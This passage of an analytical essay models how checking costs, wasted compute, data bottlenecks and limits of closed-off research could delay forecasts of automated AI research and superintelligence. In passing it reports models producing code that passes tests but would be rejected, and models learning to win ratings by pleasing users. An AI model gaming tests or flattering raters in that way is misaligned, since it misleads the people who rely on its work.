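| 4% | 25 | 11 months |
| 4.5% | 22 | 16 months |
| 5% or more | 20 or less | Never |

When v is near 5 per cent, small errors in estimating it change the forecast greatly. An estimate of 4 per cent delays the Automated Coder by less than a year, while an estimate of 6 per cent implies that it can never arrive. Nobody has measured this share precisely enough to choose between the two estimates, and it probably varies by project.

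The threshold also depends on the assumption that checking never gets faster. If checking makes up 20 per cent of the work today, uplift can't exceed 5 unless checking speeds up. If checking time halves every year, the ceiling doubles every year, and uplift reaches 20 after about 28 months, a delay of 7 months. If it halves only every two years, the delay is 27 months. When the delay is long but finite, its length depends more on how fast laboratories automate checking than on today's ceiling.

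An uplift of 20 may not be the right test of an Automated Coder. Another reader of the AI Futures Project update objected that large speedups don't show AI can work without human coders, because a company that fired its coders would be left with nothing if the AI couldn't produce anything on its own. Someone replied that AI is gradually taking over more of the coding, so uplift is a reasonable guide to how close AI is to doing all of it. The objection is strongest where only a skilled coder can check the work. If checking took 1 per cent of the original time, the formula would allow an uplift of 100, but the company would still keep its coders to do the checking.

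Scarce chips could impose another ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how easily research labour can replace experiment compute. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is below 1, research speed stays below a fixed limit however many AI researchers a laboratory has, unless it gets more chips. In their production function, the limit relative to today's speed is

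γ^(−σ / (1 − σ)),

where γ is the weight on computing power when both inputs are at today's level. With γ at 0.45, the weight that Greenblatt's formula gives to experiment compute, research could become at most 2.2 times as fast if σ is 0.5, 24 times if it is 0.8, and about 1,300 times if it is 0.9. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

Whitfill and Wu used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. When they counted raw computing power, they estimated σ at 2.58, which implies no ceiling. When they instead counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one was statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero implies a ceiling, because extra labour then adds nothing without extra experiments.

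The data can't settle the matter. The study had only 27 observations and assumed that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training, a ratio based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. Whitfill and Wu warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if that ratio changed much, because assuming a fixed ratio holds the number of possible large experiments constant.

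Scarce chips set a ceiling on research speed that is separate from friction, but friction could lower it. With plentiful AI labour and a σ below 1, research speed is nearly proportional to useful experiment compute, so wasting half of the compute roughly halves research speed. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, the same waste slows research by only 27 per cent.

False gains in small experiments would lower the ceiling on research speed. Whitfill and Wu include a factor for how much a laboratory saves by learning from small experiments. If a test a thousandth the size of a full training run is trustworthy, a laboratory can run 1,000 tests with the computing power of one full run. If gains found at that scale often disappear in larger models and the laboratory needs tests ten times as big, it can run only 100, and research near the ceiling would be about a tenth as fast. Only a loss of trust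 beyond what human researchers already face would count as friction.

### Lost research output

Kwa's timelines model for METR gives another way to calculate a delay. It starts from research output, R, which combines the contributions of labour and computing power. With S for software efficiency and β for how quickly further gains get harder, the software equation is

S′ = R × S^(1 − β).

Dividing both sides by S^(1 − β) leaves R on the right and the rate at which S^β / β grows on the left. S^β therefore rises by β times the research output the laboratory accumulates.

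Suppose friction starts to remove a share h of research output. Research output is growing fast, so recent work soon makes up most of the accumulated total. S^β then approaches 1 − h times what it would have been, and the natural logarithm of S ends up lower by −ln(1 − h) / β. The logarithm of effective compute falls short by the same amount. If that logarithm normally grows by G a year, the delay in years is about

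−ln(1 − h) / (β × G).

In January 2026, software efficiency in Kwa's model is growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, so G is ln 5 + ln 2.6, or 2.56. With β at 0.65, the middle of Kwa's range, halving research output adds 0.69 / (0.65 × 2.56) = 0.42 years, or 5 months. Halving the gain in Kokotajlo's model also adds 5 months, but the match is a coincidence.

The delay builds up over time, because friction doesn't undo past progress. If the friction begins now, a level of effective compute that was one year away arrives about 3 months late, and a level that was two years away arrives nearly 5 months late.

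The delay also depends on β, which measures how quickly gains get harder to find. Halving research output adds 11 months at a β of 0.3 but only 3 months at a β of 1. The delay is shorter at a higher β because a laboratory that has fallen behind has easier improvements left to find than one that is ahead, and this helps it catch up more when gains get harder quickly.

This calculation leaves out the feedback from better AI to faster research. With lower effective compute, AI can do fewer research tasks, so people have more work left and research output falls again. This can be approximated by replacing β with

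β − α × v × f,

where α is the exponent on labour, v is how quickly automation increases with effective compute, and f is the fraction of tasks that AI can do. (This v is Kwa's symbol and has nothing to do with the checking share above.)

With Kwa's parameters at the middle of their ranges, feedback makes the shortfall in effective compute about 13 per cent larger as f approaches 1. With the fastest automation and the largest labour exponent he allows, feedback makes it 56 per cent larger. If β is also at the bottom of its range, feedback makes the shortfall more than four times as large. Effective compute also grows faster in those cases, so the delay doesn't increase as much as the shortfall. If α × v × f exceeds β, the approximation fails because early losses compound instead of levelling off.

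With every input at the middle of its range, Kwa's two equations give 99 per cent automation of AI research in early 2033, a few months after the published median. Halving research output from January 2026 onwards delays that date by about 9 months. Feedback explains a small part of the increase from 5 months to 9. Most of the increase comes from Kwa's assumption that growth in staff and computing power slows after 2029, so the same shortfall takes longer to make up.

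Friction delays the median date much more in this model if it slows automation itself. The middle of Kwa's range for 1/v, the slowness of automation, is 2.85. According to the METR note, the median date reaches 2036 only when 1/v exceeds 3.6. Raising 1/v by about a quarter therefore adds around three years, several times the delay from losing half of all research output.

Such a rise could happen if AI became more capable but people still couldn't trust it with many more tasks. Even without added friction, the forecasters disagree about 1/v enough to matter. Kwa notes that David Rein would put the range at 2.1 to 4.2. The midpoint, 3.15, adds about a year.

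### Wasted labour and wasted chips

The losses in earlier sections fall partly on people's time and partly on computing power. To find the delay from either, multiply the delay for lost research output by the exponent on the input that the laboratory wastes. If it wastes a share w of an input with exponent e, the delay before feedback is

−e × ln(1 − w) / (β × G).

At the middle of Kwa's ranges, the exponents are about 0.21 for labour and 0.69 for computing power. Greenblatt's central values are 0.55 and 0.45. The table uses the same β and G for both and assumes that the waste affects only research, not the computing power for training the final model.

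| What the laboratory wastes | Delay with Kwa's exponents | Delay with Greenblatt's exponents |
|---|---|---|
| Half of its research labour | 1.1 months | 2.7 months |
| Half of its experiment compute | 3.4 months | 2.2 months |

Wasting a given share of chips slows research about three times as much as wasting the same share of labour under Kwa's exponents, but wasting labour is slightly worse under Greenblatt's. Kwa gives computing power the larger exponent throughout his range, while the bottom of Greenblatt's range for labour, 0.3, would bring the two exponents close together.

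Part of the disagreement may come from different definitions of labour. Greenblatt's exponent applies to how fast everyone works, while Kwa's applies to the amount of labour. Greenblatt notes that making a company's staff several times faster is worth much more than hiring several times as many people. If doubling the staff were worth only as much as making everyone 1.4 times as fast, Greenblatt's exponent on the number of staff would be about 0.28, which is within Kwa's range.

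The loss therefore depends on how a laboratory organises its checking. If every researcher spends half the day reviewing agents' work, the whole laboratory moves at half speed, and Greenblatt's larger exponent gives the better estimate. If half the staff do all the reviewing and the rest can work at full speed without waiting for them, the loss should be closer to Kwa's estimate.

In the screening example, agents got 55 per cent as much from each unit of computing power as human researchers did. If the same were true of all a laboratory's experiments, the delay would be 3 months with Kwa's exponents and 2 months with Greenblatt's. If a careful test used as much computing power as 30 quick ones, agents would get only a third as much from each unit as human researchers, and the delays would be 5.5 and 3.6 months.

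These figures apply only to losses that begin now, because the model's fivefold yearly growth in software efficiency already reflects earlier false starts and checking.

### How large would a discount have to be?

The final table compares the discounts and shows how large each would have to be to add one, three or five years. The first three rows apply to Kokotajlo's 21-month forecast for the Automated Coder. The last two apply to 99 per cent automation in Kwa's model, starting from early 2033. They are rougher because they include feedback and the slowdown in computing power.

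A level discount adds several years only if it removes almost all of the gain from uplift. For a three-year delay, Kokotajlo's coding uplift of 2 would have to be less than 1.01 in reality, which is below METR's lowest estimate. For slower growth to cause the same delay, the gain would have to double every 13.5 months instead of every 5. But in Kwa's model, the slowest automation in his range is enough to cause a five-year delay.

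| Discount | Example | Delay in the example | Needed for one year | Needed for three years | Needed for five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level: unreal share of the present gain | 50% | 5 months | 81% | 99.3% | 99.98% |
| Growth rate: doubling time, up from 5 months | 7.5 months | 11 months | 7.8 months | 13.5 months | 19.1 months |
| Ceiling: share of the work that is fixed checking | 4% | 11 months | 4.1% | 4.97% | 4.999% |
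| Kwa's model: share of research output lost | 50% | 9 months | 60% | Over 90% | About 98% |
| Kwa's model: slowness of automation (1/v), up from 2.85 | 3.6 | About 3 years | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.2 |

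## Would AI research cut off from the world improve only its test scores?

Agents that invent a faster training method can test it by training a model with it. A laboratory has no such test for most other skills, and the strongest argument for a ceiling starts from there. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, doubts that superintelligence in every field would quickly follow the automation of AI research. He thinks automated researchers confined to a datacentre would keep raising their models' test scores, but these gains would not carry over to the outside world.

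### Why scores might rise without skill

Reed argues that AI models become good at what they get to practise. This would explain why their abilities are so uneven. For example, models could beat Stanford law graduates on the bar exam but come nowhere near practising law. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training exercises for AI models, where an engineer spends a week on an exercise that fixes one observed weakness. If most skills need such work, automating AI research won't give models every other skill at once.

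AI companies also lack the data for most kinds of practice. The internet is full of computer code, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to write it. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but few records of people doing the work. Reed's example is Dominion, a tabletop game with plenty of online strategy advice. Claude writes convincingly about the game but doesn't play it well. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

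A common reply is that better algorithms will let models learn from much less data, as people do. Reed answers that even a very efficient learner gains nothing where the relevant data don't exist. He doubts, for example, that any AI company has data showing which of several drone designs would help Ukraine most.

Reed also doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. To find out whether a new training method makes models better at running restaurants, a laboratory would need a test that reflects success in real restaurants, and automated researchers who don't understand the business can't write one. He points to METR's finding that maintainers would reject many code changes that pass automated tests. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, describes a similar problem in medicine, where a sepsis prediction tool did well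 in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

Reed's most speculative claim is that some of the necessary information doesn't exist until people act. Customers reveal their preferences by choosing between real products, so even a perfect simulator would have nothing to copy. He credits the idea to the economists Friedrich Hayek and Ludwig von Mises.

The argument about simulation is weaker where outcomes are already on record. A laboratory could get some ground truth without any new deployment by testing a model on last year's sales or court judgments, provided it had kept them out of the training data. Past records wouldn't show how customers and rivals respond to something new, so this objection weakens the market argument less than the others.

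### Which milestones would be delayed?

Reed doesn't estimate the delay, and he calls his claim about missing data partly a guess. He also exempts coding and some legal, marketing and communications work, where an AI company can be its own customer. His essay therefore gives little reason to change the forecast date for the Automated Coder. It applies mainly to the later step from superhuman AI research to superintelligence in every field.

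The takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027* allows about two months for that last step, which covers 95 years of human work. If Reed is right, part of that work is waiting for the outside world, which faster thinking doesn't shorten. If only 2 per cent of the 95 years went on waiting for customers, patients or prototypes, the waiting alone would take nearly two years.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, express a similar worry mathematically. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the wider economy. With staff and chips held fixed, algorithmic progress keeps accelerating if

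s + n × m > 1.

Here s is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms become 1 per cent more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. The same 1 per cent raises narrow capabilities by m per cent, and each 1 per cent rise in those speeds up new improvements by n per cent. Broad capabilities don't appear in this condition. For their progress to keep accelerating too, the requirement is

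s + n × m + q > 1,

where q measures how the benefit to broad capabilities changes as algorithms improve. It is negative if further improvements help less and less outside AI research. Suppose s is 0.4 and n × m is 0.8. The total is 1.2, so algorithms improve faster and faster. If q is −0.3, the total for broad capabilities is only 0.9, and their growth slows down even while algorithmic progress accelerates.

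In these terms, Reed predicts a strongly negative q. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the corresponding term for AI capabilities as a whole has been near zero. But they measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can't be used to determine whether benchmark gains carry over to other work.

### Can AI systems collect the missing data?

Greenblatt expects automated researchers to develop general learning methods and ways to improve models in particular fields, such as mechanical engineering. When a commenter asked where the data would come from, he agreed that companies would need to collect some in each field but guessed that this would be fairly easy. Companies could deploy AI systems to learn huge amounts in parallel and teach them as much as possible in simulation. Extra effort, or abilities in which AI already exceeds people, could make up for remaining weaknesses.

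Running many copies helps only if they can learn at the same time. If a model needs to learn from 10,000 sales negotiations that take three months each, 10,000 copies could finish them all in three months. But if the model must learn from one batch before the next can usefully start, ten batches take two and a half years, however many copies are running. Greenblatt's reply is therefore convincing for skills with quick results, but much less so for skills whose results take months to appear.

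Davidson offers a different reply in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, which sets out both sides of the dispute. He argues that an AI system that could quickly learn law, video games and drug prediction would probably have mastered a general way of learning. It might then need only a small amount of human data for each new field. Such efficient learning is possible, since a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice.

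Reed objects that isolated researchers couldn't develop such a learner, because they would need varied real problems to tell a better learning method from a worse one. A laboratory could partly get around this by leaving some skills out of training and measuring how quickly the model learns them later. The results would be evidence about learning speed, but only for skills the laboratory can already check.

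In the Transformer article, Reed extends his argument to AI research, which also depends on experience running huge computing clusters, coordinating many projects and making chips. He suspects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, companies would need months of recordings, and their first attempts to learn from the recordings would fail. In the article's paraphrase, he expects such delays to lengthen the takeoff by several years.

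This extension is more relevant to the dates of AI research milestones, but it is easier to dispute. AI companies have records of their own experiments and can run more whenever they have spare chips. They have much less access to chipmakers' knowledge, but a forecast of software progress with fixed computing power doesn't depend on better chips.

### How isolated is an AI company?

A company whose models have millions of users isn't cut off from the world, because people use its models for real work and then keep, correct or discard the results. Cunningham and colleagues include a loop of this kind, in which better AI raises output, and higher output brings more data and more money for chips. Reed accepts that deployment can supply the missing skills, so he disagrees with more optimistic forecasters largely about how quickly it can.

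The answer depends on whether AI companies find out how a model's work turned out. A programmer who runs Claude's code and pastes back an error message tells Anthropic within minutes that the code failed. A lawyer who uses Claude to draft a contract may not learn for years whether it holds up, and has little reason to tell Anthropic. Business customers may also refuse to share their data. Users' ratings are easier to collect, but a model can learn to earn good ratings by pleasing people instead of helping them.

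Companies can buy some of the data their users don't provide. Transformer reports that their spending on outside data has grown to billions of dollars a year, and that some people guess data generation uses about 20 per cent of their computing power. But money doesn't remove every obstacle. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds training exercises for several leading laboratories and needs experts who can attack AI systems to expose their weaknesses. He says only so many top experts are available to hire, and that scaling up too quickly would produce "slop".

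These shortages slow the spread of AI skills to new fields, but they don't set a permanent limit. Reed allows that an AI company could rebuild parts of the economy for itself, for example by opening factories and recording the workers, though he expects this to be slow and expensive. His argument therefore supports forecasting slower growth in broad capabilities for a company that keeps deploying its models widely. It supports forecasting a ceiling only if the company cuts itself off from the outside world and relies on internal research.

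### Large speedups without a runaway loop

Automation could make AI progress much faster even if that progress can't keep accelerating by itself. Wen's (2026) survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, finds that AI systems have retained useful changes to themselves and, in limited settings, become better at finding further ones. The studies it covers don't yet establish that such improvement reliably accelerates.

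Cunningham and colleagues estimate that acceleration would sustain itself only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9 per cent since coding agents launched, and they see evidence that it has been rising. The 9 per cent comes from engineers' reported uplift, so it may be too high if those reports have become more inflated over time.

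Greenblatt argues that full automation of AI research would bring a large speedup without meeting this condition. A laboratory would get a one-time boost from an enormous supply of AI labour. Computing power added later would also be worth more, because it would provide research labour as well as experiments.

He illustrates this with a run of the AI Futures Model that narrowly misses a runaway loop. In the year after full automation, the run still produces a little over two years of progress, while the research speedup multiplier rises from 24 to 270. The multiplier is far larger than the increase in the actual pace because it compares AI with what people could achieve alone at the same stage, when further improvements are much harder to find. A second model gives about 2.5 years of progress once he allows for gains that earlier AI systems would already have found.

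A commenter reached a similar result with a simpler calculation. Let g_S, g_L and g_E be the growth rates of software efficiency, research labour and experiment compute. Then

g_S = r × (α × g_L + (1 − α) × g_E),

where α is labour's share of research input, and r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when research input doubles. The commenter assumes that labour and experiment compute grow at the same rate before automation. Afterwards, better software increases AI labour in proportion, and each doubling of computing power doubles it twice, so g_L becomes g_S + 2 × g_E. Solving for g_S and dividing by its earlier value gives a speedup of

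(1 + α) / (1 − α × r).

Software progress becomes 4.5 times as fast if α is 0.5 and α × r is two thirds, or 3 times as fast if α × r is 0.5. If software and computing power contribute equally to AI progress, overall progress is 2 to 2.75 times as fast. These figures assume computing power keeps growing at its old rate. Greenblatt notes that its growth may have slowed by then, in which case the same speedup would apply to a slower starting pace.

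Wasting a constant share of AI labour wouldn't change this speedup, but wasting a growing share would reduce it. Suppose each doubling of apparent labour increases useful labour only 1.7-fold, because larger teams of agents repeat more work and produce more false results. With α × r at two thirds, the speedup of software progress then falls from 4.5 to about 2.5, and the speedup of overall progress from 2.75 to about 1.75. In *Lossy self-improvement*, Lambert (2026) accepts that AI improves AI research but expects such losses to increase as laboratories add agents.

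Another commenter asked Greenblatt why automated researchers would be so much faster if experiments remained scarce. If they were only as good as human researchers, why would they need only half or a quarter as many experiments for each success? The commenter thought research taste comes almost entirely from experience of similar experiments, so more thinking would soon bring diminishing returns. As a partial answer, the commenter suggested that automated coding might make experiments much more efficient, and that AI systems could learn from every experiment a company runs, whereas people in different teams have to tell each other what they found.

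One commenter raised a more fundamental objection. They think models learn deep skills only when a company trains a new version. Even if an AI system thought 200 times as fast as a person, it could use only the skills it already had until the next release. Research that requires many new skills in sequence would then advance only as fast as companies released new models, even if every job were automated.

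Greenblatt replied that this sounded like 98 per cent automation, since such systems couldn't find fundamentally new methods. He also thought that AI at the limits of present methods would be able to invent better ones. The commenter insisted that the systems would be fully automated but slow, and gave about a 50 per cent chance that a takeoff would begin by 2032 or 2033. In the commenter's view, the limit lasts only until someone invents a way for models to learn deep skills quickly. The delay comes from slow learning and would exist even if every reported result were genuine, so it isn't Goodhart friction.

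### Checkable and open-ended work

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take the possibility of self-improving AI seriously but see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. They also argue that human and organisational change will set the pace at which AI transforms society. That could be true even if AI research became many times faster, so it isn't a reason to lower forecasts of the research speedup. The same goes for Narayanan's (2026) argument, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

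Kapoor and his co-authors cite the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, which MIT Technology Review covered in August 2026, as evidence of the chasm. Researchers rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents' initial hypotheses resembled the original researchers' early ideas, but the agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

The agents could also ask AI reviewers for feedback, which tests, on a small scale, Reed's claim that automated researchers can't judge success in work they haven't mastered. Their own reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the problems human experts later raised. A company could use a reliable reviewer to train better research agents. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. The agents also gave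 too much weight to a lenient outside tool that had recommended accepting early drafts.

Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising another MIT Technology Review article, reports more recent evidence from METR. In November, METR found that capabilities were still improving exponentially on some tasks. But when it asked models to design new tests of AI, its researchers considered none of the results useful. This supports Reed's concern, because isolated researchers would have to design their own tests. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

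Both studies found a gap between checkable and open-ended work, but neither alone shows that the gap is growing. To show growth, researchers would have to give the same open-ended tasks to successive generations of models. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their evaluations regularly.

In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the same team say that agents could speed up narrow work, such as making models more efficient, but don't expect this to cause explosive progress. But efficiency gains are a large part of what the research speedup multiplier measures, so it could rise quickly even if the sceptics are right about broader capabilities.

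The essay also warns that if many bottlenecks remain, a hundredfold speedup of the work AI can do would barely increase the overall pace. The size of the increase depends on the share of the work AI can do, which the essay doesn't estimate. By the ceiling formula, speeding up half of the work a hundredfold doubles the pace, while speeding up 95 per cent makes progress about 17 times as fast.

Cunningham and colleagues describe a similar limit within AI training. Suppose two processes each use half the computing power. If agents make one of them ten times as efficient but can't improve the other, training becomes only 1.8 times as efficient overall. Even if the improved process needed no computing power, overall efficiency would only double. The result would be a "growth spurt," their term for rapid gains that fade unless AI also starts to improve the other process. They expect the largest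 gains where checking takes few resources, as in running finished models more efficiently, and smaller gains in designing new model architectures.

### What kind of discount do the sceptics propose?

Sceptics often say that AI self-improvement is limited without saying whether they mean slower growth or a maximum. For example, a researcher named Yang says in Der Spiegel (2026) that an AI system unable to judge its own results may stop improving after the first loop. The table sorts these claims by the kind of discount they imply.

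| Source | Discount implied | Size given |
|---|---|---|
| Reed | Ceiling on broad capabilities without wide deployment | None in the essay, but "several years" in Transformer's paraphrase |
| Commenter on deep skills | Ceiling until models can learn quickly | None, but a 50% chance of takeoff by 2032 or 2033 |
| Yang, in Der Spiegel | Ceiling if AI can't judge its own results | None |
| AI as Normal Technology | Ceiling if some research can't be automated | None |
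| Kapoor and colleagues | Growth-rate discount on forecasts based on checkable tasks | None |
| Lambert | Growth-rate discount | None |
| Naam | Level and growth-rate discounts on the length of tasks AI can do | Horizons 33 to 41 times too long, with a growing gap |

Lambert expects progress to be closer to linear than exponential, and the effect on forecast dates depends on what grows linearly. If coding uplift in Kokotajlo's simplest forecast kept rising each month by the same amount as at the start, it would take nearly 11 years to reach 20, instead of 21 months. But if Lambert's claim is about benchmark scores, linear growth in those scores could still accompany exponential growth in effective compute, and the delay might be small or zero.

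Naam's figures are easier to convert into time. If task horizons double every four months, a forecast whose horizon is 33 times too long is about 20 months ahead of reality. The horizons in the original *AI 2027* scenario are 111 to 114 times as long as those measured inside OpenAI and Google, which puts the scenario about 27 months ahead. A forecaster who starts from measured uplift, or who already requires a much longer horizon before assuming automation, has no reason to add these delays in full.
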